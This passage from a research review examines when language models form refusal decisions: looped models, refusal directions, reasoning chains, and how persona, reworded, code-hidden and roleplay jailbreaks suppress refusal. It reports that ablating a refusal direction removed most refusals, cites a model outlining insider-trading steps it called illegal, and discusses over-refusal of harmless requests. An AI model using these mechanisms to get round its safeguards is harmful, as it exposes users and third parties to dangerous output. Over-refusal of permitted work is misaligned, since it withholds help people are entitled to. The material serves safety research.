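| Loops | Harm probe (AUC) | Refusal gap | Harmful answers | Maths problems solved | Answers to harmful prompts passing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.967 | 0.133 | 62.2% | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| 2 | 0.987 | 0.644 | 20.5% | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.785 | 5.4% | 79.2% | 99.6% |
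| 4 | 0.986 | 0.827 | 3.8% | 77.5% | 100% |

After one loop, harm was almost as readable as it would ever be, but only 16 per cent of the refusal gap was present. The share was 36 per cent in Ouro-1.4B and 56 per cent in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the largest of the three models. The one-loop row above is based on only 98 usable answers to harmful prompts. The two-loop row is more reliable, as is the one-loop result for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, where 96 per cent of answers passed the filter and the share of harmful answers rose from 3.5 to 34.4 per cent. In one of those harmful answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that insider trading was illegal but still outlined the steps in its reply.

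This looks like early recognition followed by a late decision, but "early" here means after one loop of Ouro, which is a full pass through its layers. Reading harm after one loop is therefore like reading it at the last layer of an ordinary model, which has no counterpart to the remaining loops. Each of those loops processes the whole prompt again, so attention can draw on the request tokens again.

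*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) classifies Huginn as a "re-read" design and Ouro as a "carry" design. Huginn feeds the original input back in at every loop, while Ouro passes on only the state. These labels describe the architecture and don't show whether refusal depends on rereading. Even in Ouro, a later loop could re-evaluate the request, because the state includes a vector for every request token.

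Azizi and colleagues computed a refusal direction after each loop to find out what was missing after the first. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the direction's cosine similarity with the final one was 0.49 after one loop, 0.91 after two and 0.99 after three. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it was 0.84 after one loop, and that model also kept the most refusal. The researchers conclude that the information about harm is present before the direction that turns it into a refusal has settled.

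Each of their interventions supports this best in a different model. Removing the final direction at full depth cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95 to 13 per cent in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98 to 75 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95 to 89 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Adding it after one loop in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking raised refusals of harmful prompts from 32 to 91 per cent and of harmless ones from 49 to 69. In the other two models, adding it raised both by similar amounts, which restored refusals but not the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

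The direction also changes in the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, which has no loops. Its cosine with the final direction was 0.04 a quarter of the way through the layers and 0.53 at three quarters. An ordinary model can handle this change because each layer has its own weights, which can suit the direction the signal has at that point, whereas Ouro applies the same weights to the state in every loop.

Extra loops in Ouro apparently do more than carry a finished result forward. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the paper that introduced Ouro, reports that the model's answers became safer as the number of loops rose from one to eight, twice the number used in training. Refusal changed little between the third loop and the fourth, which on its own could suggest that Ouro had mostly decided by then.

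Later loops may also reverse a correct judgement. Azizi and colleagues calculated that if the best number of loops could be chosen for each prompt with hindsight, the refusal gap in Ouro-1.4B would rise from 0.712 at the full four loops to 0.896 at an average of 1.5. The gain can come only from prompts that the model handles correctly with fewer loops and wrongly with four. But picking the best of four attempts also raises the gap by chance, and these figures include answers that the filter would have removed.

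Training strongly affects when refusal appears. Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B further safety training in two ways. One corrected the output of the last loop, and the other corrected the output of a loop chosen at random for each example. After one loop, the refusal gap was 0.118 with the usual last-loop training and 0.399 with random-loop training. One loop is evidently enough computation to turn much more of the harm information into refusals than it does with last-loop training. The released model may lack refusal after one loop because its training didn't require it, rather than because the judgement takes four loops to form.

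Huginn shows a similar pattern over a longer range of loops. After last-loop safety training, it gave harmful answers to 3.1 per cent of prompts at 32 loops, 4.0 per cent at 8 and 19.4 per cent at 4, so most of its refusal was in place after a quarter of the usual loops. Random-loop training kept harmful answers at or below 4 per cent at every depth, but after a single loop the refusal gap was only 0.003, meaning the model refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones.

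### Scoring a decision without generating text

Compounding errors matter only if the model has to write an answer, so Azizi and colleagues instead gave it two fixed sentences, one that begins to comply and one that refuses, and compared their probabilities in a single pass. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability for 40.5 per cent of harmful prompts at full depth and 77 per cent after one loop. For harmless prompts the figure rose only from 76 to 78 per cent, which suggests that the shift towards complying was specific to harmful requests.

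The method's results can differ from what a model writes. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B preferred the complying sentence for 89.5 per cent of harmful prompts, but refused nearly as many when it wrote an answer. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the measure showed no effect of depth. Subtracting the change on harmless prompts also doesn't fully remove the effect of general damage. The shift towards compliance, measured in log-probability, was 0.30 greater on harmful prompts than on harmless ones in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, but 0.88 greater in the seven-layer Qwen model that could no longer write words. The comparison is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the shortened model still works.

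Another option is to keep all the layers and remove most of the tokens. In *SimLens*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the full prompt up to a chosen layer, then passed only the opening marker and the last prompt token through the remaining layers. With LLaMA-7B on yes-or-no questions, dropping the other tokens after layer 16 of 32 gave 84.9 per cent correct answers. Applying the output step directly to layer 16 gave none. The upper layers were needed to turn the layer-16 state into a usable answer, but they could do so without access to the other prompt tokens.

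Ma and colleagues didn't study refusals, but their method would suit that purpose. The opening marker holds no information about the request, and the later layers could still produce the refusal. If a chat model still favoured refusal words after losing all the other tokens at layer 16, the refusal would not depend on any later layer reading the request or the template's summary of it. As in the combined test in the previous section, the experimenter would also have to replace the harm information at the decision position.

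## Disguised harmful requests and wrongly refused harmless ones

Chat models sometimes answer disguised harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones. These errors work as natural experiments because recognizing harm and refusing rise and fall together on ordinary requests, so researchers can tell the two apart only when the model makes a mistake.

### Failed recognition and override

A model may answer a disguised request because it never recognised the harm, because it recognised the harm but formed no refusal, or because it formed a refusal that later layers reversed. Only the reversal is an override. Suppose a researcher could read harm and refusal perfectly on a scale from 0 to 10 in a 32-layer model that refuses when the refusal signal ends above 5:

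| What went wrong | Harm at layers 10, 20, 32 | Refusal at layers 10, 20, 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm never recognised | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Harm recognised, no refusal formed | 7, 8, 8 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Refusal overridden | 7, 8, 8 | 2, 8, 1 |

The upper two rows are compatible with persistence, since the model may have settled early on answering and kept to that. A harm reading that rises and then falls counts as an override only if a refusal signal falls with it.

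A model can also fail to refuse without reversing an earlier tendency to refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a competition between attention heads that promote safety and heads that promote continuing the text. If both effects build up over the same layers and the effect of the continuation heads is always slightly stronger, the model never favors refusal, so there is no refusal to override.

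### Three disguises, three patterns

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, took readings from disguised requests that had succeeded in getting a harmful answer. One kind of disguise gives the model a persona, another rewords the request so that it sounds innocent, and another hides it in computer code. The researchers fitted a harmfulness direction at the last request token and a refusal direction at a template marker after it, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. At layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, they found:

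| Request | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction | Harm reading during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Reworded | Below harmless requests | High | High |
| Hidden in code | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Moderate |

The model seems to have recognized the harm in the persona row without refusing, and to have missed it in the code row. The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the refusal reading was high and the model answered anyway. The last few layers might have overridden a refusal, but nobody tested that. The refusal direction may also respond to something other than refusal, such as a sensitive topic, because it came from comparing harmful instructions with everyday conversation. The low harm reading probably also reflects wording to some extent, because it was already strongly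 negative in layers 0 to 4, where the model has done little processing.

Chua and colleagues report that the patterns hold across the layers where the two directions are distinct. There is no sign in those layers of a refusal that forms and then collapses, but one could still occur in earlier layers, around layer 12, where the directions are too similar to separate. The patterns also differ between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, persona and reworded requests had moderate to high readings on both directions, and only the code disguise produced the same pattern as in Llama.

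The return of recognition during the answer is less surprising given that the model is by then processing its own harmful text, and that the researchers took each group's reading at the token where it peaked. Still, it shows that a model can fail to recognise a request as harmful and yet represent its own answer as harmful.

They then trained the models to raise the two signals together. In Llama, this cut the success rate of reworded requests from 47 to 6 per cent, but that of code-disguised requests only from 35 to 29 per cent. They attribute the difference to the code requests producing almost no harm signal for the training to use. However, ordinary training on the same refusals reduced the success rate of reworded requests about as much, to 4.7 per cent, and raised that of code-disguised requests to 45.5 per cent. The contrast between the disguises supports their explanation, but linking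 the two signals may not be what made the model safer.

Studies disagree about whether models recognise disguised requests early. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), simple classifiers could still identify them from early-layer states, and the disguise seemed to break the link between those layers and the middle ones. In *JailbreakLens* (2024), probes classified most disguised requests as safe in roughly the first ten layers, and classified some kinds as harmful only in deeper layers. Probes on early layers often depend on wording, which a disguise changes, so either result could come from the prompts used to train the probe. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), the disguises that lowered the harm reading most were not the ones that worked most often.

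### Roleplay and the start of the answer

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined recognition without refusal more closely. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and computed the difference in means twice, once for plain requests (r) and once for the same requests inside a roleplay (d). The share of the plain difference that survives is

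strength = (d · r) / (r · r)

If r is (3, 4) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 5/25, or 0.2.

In the late layers of three models, when roleplay stopped the models from refusing, the strength was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template markers where the answer starts. When the models still refused, the strength at those markers was 0.26 to 0.30, so a model can evidently refuse with less than a third of the usual difference there. For most models, the plain prompts had a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, which could have contributed to the drop, but Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern.

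The high reading at the request tokens is weak evidence of a judgement, because those tokens still include the harmful words. If the disguise is text added after the request, the reading is guaranteed to stay high, because later text can't change the states at the request tokens in any layer. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* uses this to detect disguised requests. The internal pattern that leads to refusal often remains just after the harmful word, even when the refusal signal at the final token has become weak.

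The strength score compares token positions, so it can't show whether refusal never formed or formed and then weakened. Interventions help more. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected model components with their outputs from a run that lacked one element of the roleplay. On held-out requests, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 cut harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. Replacing the MLP output in layer 10 cut them by 33.3 points, and replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 12 cut them by 29.5 points.

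These layers come no later than layers 15 to 17, where restoring the original model's state brought refusal back in the patching experiments on the same model. The roleplay therefore seems to stop refusal from forming instead of reversing it afterwards. This isn't conclusive, since a correction at layer 10 could also be strong enough to survive a later override. Some of the edits also made the models more likely to refuse requests in general. Adding an average correction for one element of the roleplay raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

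*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) points to a similar depth. In its diagrams of which features affect the output, the early layers look much alike, but a successful attack activates different features in layers 10 to 20. However, the paper compares individual prompts by eye.

### Signals that fade before the output

If disguises worked by overriding an early judgement of harm, their effects should appear in the late layers. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024) found that disguised and plain harmful prompts had similar internal states until the late layers, and took this as a sign that the disguises interfere there. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found that disguises shifted the states from the low layers onward. Both papers compared whole states, so the differences they measured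 could reflect the disguise's format as well as any change in refusal.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found a signal that was strongest in the middle and upper-middle layers. They applied the logit lens at every token of a prompt and computed the entropy of the predicted next word:

H = −sum of p × log(p)

Entropy measures uncertainty. Two words with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The researchers then measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall from one token to the next. At about 69 per cent of the model's depth, the share of steps in the direction typical of harmful prompts separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.941 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The signal was strongest between roughly 50 and 85 per cent of the depth.

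A second measure, based on the ranking of all the entropies in the prompt, weakened at the last layer:

| Model | AUC at about 69% of depth | AUC at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.798 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.796 | 0.458 |

Nikolenko and colleagues suggest that the last layer suppresses or reorganises the signal. The large drop occurs only in Gemma, and they used the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, which had no chat training and so no trained refusal to override. The harmful prompts were also mostly plain requests from standard collections, and the researchers didn't check how the models would answer, so the drop isn't evidence that a refusal was overridden. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the AUC of the step measure fell to between 0.35 and 0.44, below chance. The signal therefore seems to depend more on how a prompt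 is built than on whether it is harmful.

A forum post by Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reports a pattern closer to what an override would produce. Hoffend tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, on 300 sets of three prompts. For each set, Hoffend measured how far the final token's state moved between a baseline prompt and a harmful or disguised variant, then subtracted how far it moved for a harmless paraphrase. For plain harmful requests, this difference peaked at layers 75 to 77 and fell by 6 to 13 per cent by the output. For disguised requests, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51 per cent.

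This measures a distance between states, which can shrink without any refusal signal falling. In the disguised example printed in the post, the baseline is the same request without the disguise, so the comparison captures what the disguise added to the state, and the harm in the request largely cancels out. Extra formatting could easily affect the state more in the middle of the network than near the output. Hoffend acknowledges that the study lacks harmless requests with the same formatting. It also has no interventions and covers only one model. The experiment would be worth repeating with those harmless requests as a control and a measurement along a refusal direction.

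The best candidate for an override is still the last attention part of Sarvam-30B, and the requests in that experiment were not disguised.

### Small changes at layer 3 or layer 11

The average over many disguised requests can hide differences between them. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead looked for the smallest internal change that would make a model refuse one disguised request. They ran the plain version, which the model refused, and the disguised version, which it answered. Then they patched sparse-autoencoder features from the plain run into the disguised run, one feature at one token at a time. After each patch, they estimated which patch would bring the probabilities for the first answer token closest to those of the plain run, and made that one next.

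In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes were enough on average to restore refusal. For one disguised request about obtaining illegal firearms, two changes at layer 11 were enough. One, at a template marker, strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other, at a punctuation mark, weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code. Five changes at layer 3 also worked, but they are harder to interpret because the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

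The case doesn't identify either layer as the one where the model decides. Everything at layer 3 passes through layer 11 and the layers above it, so changes at both depths would work whether the model commits at layer 15 or at layer 28. If the edited features carry information about harm, the case shows only that the decision to answer was still open after layer 11. It doesn't show even that if one of the features is itself a refusal signal, because the edit may then have replaced a decision the model had already made.

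The positions of the changes give more evidence about rereading. At layer 3, Kumar and Ahuja's method mostly chose request tokens. At layer 7 it chose neither request tokens nor template markers much more often, and at layer 15 it mostly chose template markers, as we would expect if information about the request moves to the markers. But it still chose some request tokens at layer 15, and a change there can reach the first answer token only if a later layer attends to that position. Some of those changes may have contributed little, since the method could make up to 20. It also counted a refusal as restored when the first token matched, though the full answer isn't always a refusal in that case.

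### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks on alarming text, such as translating a sentence about violence or labelling its sentiment. The model's states grouped mainly by task, most clearly at layer 12 of 32. The states for wrongly refused requests were close to those for answered requests for the same task, and away from those for refused harmful requests. This fits the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that, at the last token of the request, the states for refused harmless requests still resemble those for other harmless requests. However, a small shift in the right direction may be enough to cause a refusal, so being close to answered requests doesn't mean that the refusal signal is weak.

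The researchers next looked for attention heads that control these refusals. They patched one head at a time, copying its output at the final token from an answered prompt into a refused one. The three most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, each reversed 3 of 49 wrong refusals. None of the 15 heads they tried reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests, but with only 10 cases the true rate could be as high as about 30 per cent. Maskey and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread over many parts of the model, and they don't claim to have found the circuit responsible.

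Changing the whole state had a much larger effect. Steering at layer 30 alone cut wrong refusals from 55 to 17.55 per cent. Removing a general refusal direction cut them to 25 per cent, but also cut refusals of harmful requests from 65 to 20 per cent. With steering that depended on the task, the model made no wrong refusals and refused 30 per cent of harmful requests.

Maskey and colleagues suggest that late attention heads make the final decision. It seems more likely to me that the decision happens earlier and layer 30 is simply a convenient place to change the result.

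The state at layer 30 of 32 is close to the output, so steering there can remove a refusal whether it formed at layer 12 or layer 29. Steering several middle and late layers worked better than steering layer 30 alone, which suggests that the refusal signal is already present in earlier layers.

The swap test would be more direct. An experimenter could take a translation request that the model wrongly refuses and, at layer 20, replace the activations for the alarming sentence with those for a bland one. If the model then translates, the refusal was not yet fixed at that layer.

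## Decisions made or changed while the answer is being written

Most of the experiments so far examined only the pass that produces the first token of the answer. Suppose a model settles on refusing at layer 15 of that pass and the decision reaches the output unchanged. The model can still end up answering the request, because it starts a new pass at the first layer for the next token, with one more token in its input. There are therefore three separate questions: whether a decision settles at some layer within a pass, whether the outcome is settled before the first token, and whether later tokens can reverse it.

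The last two questions are about probabilities, because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. The same request can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. The outcome is settled at some point in the text if the model, restarted many times from that point, nearly always refuses or nearly always complies. Here are four single runs, with invented refusal rates for restarts from each point:

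| Run | Before the first token | After the first sentence | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled from the start | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Settled by the first sentence | 50% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Settled gradually | 50% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Reversed | 90% | 70% | 25% | 0% |

In the second and third runs, no layer of the first pass can have settled the outcome, so searching that pass for a commitment depth would be pointless. Every restart begins with the same prompt and therefore has the same states at the end of the prompt, yet half the restarts end in refusal and half don't.

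Reversed runs must be rare. If the refusal rate is 90 per cent before the first token, only one run in ten ends in an answer. An experimenter can produce reversals more often only by inserting text that the model would rarely have written itself.

### What one pass leaves for the next

The layer at which a decision forms affects how it can reach later tokens. Attention in layer 16 reads the vectors of earlier positions as they enter layer 16, so it can use everything that layers 1 to 15 added there. If layer 15 stores a refusal at the decision position, layers 16 and above can read it in every later pass. Later attention can't read a refusal that forms only in the last layer, so that refusal affects the next pass only through the word the software picks. If the last layer gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and the software happens to pick "Okay", the refusal isn't passed on.

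An early decision should therefore last better over many tokens if later layers use it, but they may not. In Sarvam-30B, the effect of steering during a single pass faded before the output, so Kompella and Mahajan steered at every token. A decision can also last through the text the model has already written. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", most of the likely continuations are refusals, whatever its earlier states contain.

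### Ordinary chat models

Qi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. If so, the rest of a refusal is largely a continuation of its opening. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) go further in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and say that a chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning has to decide whether to refuse at the boundary between the prompt and the answer.

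That seems too strict. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that, for some disguised requests to ordinary chat models, the scores favoured compliance words before the answer began but, on average, favoured refusal words while the model was writing it.

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, looked for the moment of refusal in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. They gave it 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 ordinary clinical questions. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and answered the other six. They then passed the state of every token at layer 41 to a verbalizer, a separate network trained to describe such states in plain language. Another language model labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

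A safety concern appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused, and none of the ordinary questions. It also appeared in the six unsafe requests that the model answered. Explicit refusal appeared during the answer to all 14 refused requests and to none of the six unsafe requests it answered. Hauke and colleagues conclude that the model seems to commit to refusing only once it starts generating the answer.

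The first result is a clear case of recognition without refusal, although it comes from only six requests. The conclusion about timing is weaker. Refusal language also appeared during reading in 5 of the 14 refused cases, so it wasn't confined to generation. It appeared during the answer in all 14, but that was almost certain to happen because the model was writing a refusal at the time. A refusal could also have formed during reading in a layer other than 41, or in a form that the verbalizer doesn't describe.

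### When the reasoning is part of the outcome

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds of tokens long, before the answer that the user sees. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much this text affects refusal in four such models. Three were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning, partly by reasoning about written safety policies.

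The researchers used 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each one, the model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the outcome was settled before the reasoning began, fixing the chain of thought should make little difference to how much the scores vary. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first over all the answers to a request and then over answers that share the same reasoning:

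| Model | Average score | Variation, same request | Variation, same request and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The variation fell in every model, and in GPT-OSS it almost disappeared. But the variation would fall somewhat even if the reasoning had no effect, because the second figure comes from groups of only five answers. For example, if 24 of the 25 answers to a request are refusals and one, by chance, is not, the standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Four of the five groups have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth has 0.4, so the average is 0.08.

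Individual requests give better evidence. One request asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for a fake news story that would cause panic. Of the model's five chains of thought, two led to a refusal in all ten samples, and the other three led to full or nearly full compliance. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so for this request the outcome depended on what the model had written in its chain of thought.

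Such requests are a minority in some models. GPT-OSS's average variation of 0.045 is about what we would see if 9 per cent of requests had an even chance of either outcome and the rest had a fixed outcome. So for most requests in this collection, the outcome was nearly settled before GPT-OSS wrote anything.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the reasoning the outcome settles, using 32 requests per model on which different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a chain, let the model rewrite everything after it ten times, and then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation in outcomes dropped sharply near the beginning, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS it declined gradually. They compared only these two models this way, and the models differ in size as well as training,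 so it's not clear that distillation explains the contrast.

The researchers then inserted opening sentences in the distilled model. For a request about identity theft, two openings with nearly the same meaning gave average scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 runs each. The opening that led to refusal described someone asking for help, while the other treated the topic as a problem to work on. The same two openings gave 0.13 and 1.00 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model. Since the request was the same and the researchers supplied the openings, the openings must have caused the difference.

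*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found, in small samples, that changing the content of GPT-OSS-20B's later reasoning could turn compliance into refusal or refusal into compliance.

### "Okay" before a refusal

Both of those opening sentences began with "Okay". Yang and colleagues examined this pattern in *First Token Matters*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and the ordinary chat models from the same families. They applied the logit lens to the first generated token and sorted the responses to harmful requests by whether the model eventually refused. In the deep layers, words like "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top in both groups, while "I" and "Sorry" fell. In one example, "Okay" and "Alright" had a combined probability of about 1 at layer 32, and "I" had roughly 0.

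This also happens in responses that end in refusal, so it isn't an override in the sense used here, although Yang and colleagues describe it as the deep layers overriding the model's safety representations.

They measured how far the states lie along a set of refusal directions, averaged over all layers. While reading a harmful prompt, the reasoning models partly matched the ordinary chat models, but their refusal readings dropped at the first generated token. Relative to the average strength of the readings, the gap between the two kinds of model widened by 189 per cent for the Llama pair and by 20 per cent for the smaller Qwen pair. The Llama-based reasoning model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts, so part of the change may come from starting to reason.

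Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" reduced the share of harmful answers from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the Llama-based model and from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the Qwen-based one. Adding the refusal direction only at the first generated token reduced the original shares to 7.4 and 15.0 per cent respectively. So for many of these requests, the prompt had not settled whether the model would give a harmful answer.

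It's less certain that the intervention restores a judgement the model had lost. A word like "Safety" also adds new input that pushes later passes towards caution, whether or not the request is harmful. With a longer safety phrase at the start, the measure of wrongly refused requests on XSTest rose from 5.2 to 22.4 per cent in the Llama-based model, which suggests a general shift towards refusal.

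### Predicting the outcome from the first thinking token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) give the best support for the opposite view, that most reasoning comes after the decision. They trained a probe on the last layer's state at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the final answer, often thousands of tokens later, would be a refusal. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

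The probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant answers, was between 0.763 and 0.878. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the first word itself did little better than chance, as we would expect if nearly every chain of thought starts with the same few words. The researchers also scored the probe separately on harmful and harmless prompts, so it could not score well just by telling the two kinds apart. It may still have been detecting how blatant a request was.

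Probes trained at 20 points along the prompt picked up a weak signal for most of its length, and the signal rose sharply near the end. That fits the earlier evidence that refusal forms on or near the template's closing markers. But all of these probes read the last layer, so they can't show the layer at which the prediction first became possible.

The best probe was wrong about one time in eight on this measure, and the worst nearly one time in four. Some of those errors are unavoidable, because if the chance of refusal is still 50 per cent just before the first token, no probe at that point can predict the outcome of a single run better than chance.

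Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. If a share q of those answers are refusals, their measure of variation is

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0.19 when 95 per cent of the answers agree. The average was already below 0.2 at the first cut in every model. The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. But the measure compares answers that start from the same partial text. If a chain led reliably to compliance when cut at 20 per cent and reliably to refusal when complete, the variation would be low at both points and the reversal would not show.

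Other measurements in the same work show that some outcomes do change. The researchers took the majority outcome for each prompt, compliance or refusal, over 32 runs with reasoning off and again with reasoning on. The majority outcome changed for between 3 and 30 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. In three models, reasoning mostly made compliance more common on both harmful and harmless prompts, while in GPT-OSS it made refusal more common on both.

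The researchers also looked for places where the reasoning switched direction, for example from raising concerns to planning an answer. Between 15 and 34 per cent of chains contained at least one switch. To test whether a switch affected refusals, they sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. In 71 to 92 per cent of cases the refusal rate did not change significantly, and about three quarters of the switches came when at least 95 per cent of the answers already agreed. When the rate did change, it nearly always moved in the same direction as the switch. Later reasoning can therefore reverse an outcome, but most text that reads like weighing up a request has no measurable effect on the refusal rate.

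The choice of requests helps reconcile this with the results from Yamaguchi and colleagues. Both groups tested GPT-OSS-20B. One found that its outcomes settle gradually, using 32 requests chosen because different chains of thought led to different outcomes. The other found that outcomes are mostly settled early, averaging over a much broader set in which such requests are uncommon.

### Refusal words at the start of the answer

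Weng and colleagues tracked harm and refusal through the same stretch of text in six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Their layer profiles showed where in the network refusal words become more prominent. In this analysis, they measured how much the MLPs wrote toward refusal at six points in the text, summed over all layers.

Harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle than at either end. Refusal writing stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the position just before the first word of the visible answer. With reasoning switched off, the median was 13.94 at the equivalent position. In two of the models, the researchers repeated the measurement with four refusal vocabularies and found the jump every time.

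The jump would conflict with a probe that predicts the outcome at the first thinking token only if the jump were the decision. It may not be, because refusal words are unlikely in the middle of written reasoning whatever the outcome, as in Sarvam-30B. The probe can use anything in the state that correlates with the eventual outcome. A decision could be present from the first thinking token and produce refusal words only when the answer begins, just as a decision at layer 15 may produce them only at layer 30.

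Ri and colleagues also found a dip in the middle of the reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the decision fades and forms again. They measured the squared distance between the average states of refused and answered cases, divided by the variation within each group. This ratio was high at the first thinking token, fell through the body of the reasoning and rose at the end. The ratio can fall even when the distance between the groups doesn't change. For example, if the averages stay 3 units apart while the variation within the groups grows from 1 to 9, the ratio drops from 9 to 1. States in mid-reasoning vary more because each chain is on a different sentence about a different topic. Weng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the dip in their harm probe.

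There is some direct evidence that the outcome is settled before the answer starts. Weng and colleagues also copied attention outputs from a harmful request into a harmless one at the end of Qwen3-8B's chain of thought. Refusals rose only from 7 to 9 in 100, much less than without reasoning. By then the model could draw on its own written conclusions, so information about harm at a single position made little difference.

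Weng and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than refused requests with answered ones, so their result doesn't show when the outcome was settled. A direct test would use equally harmful requests, some refused and some answered, and compare a probe at the first thinking token with one just before the visible answer. If both probes predicted the size of the jump in refusal words equally well, the jump would only reflect an early decision. If the later probe did much better, the reasoning would have contributed to the decision.

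An experiment could also test whether a refusal lasts through the reasoning because of the text or because of the internal states behind it. The experimenter would take an opening sentence from the model's reasoning about a harmful request, one that doesn't name the topic and that nearly always leads to a refusal, and place it after a closely matched harmless request. In one version, the model would process the sentence afresh, so that only the words came from the harmful run. In the other, the experimenter would also copy in the sentence's states from that run at every layer. If the model refused in both versions, the words would be enough to produce the refusal. If it refused only in the second, the states would be carrying the decision, and someone reading the chain of thought could not see it.
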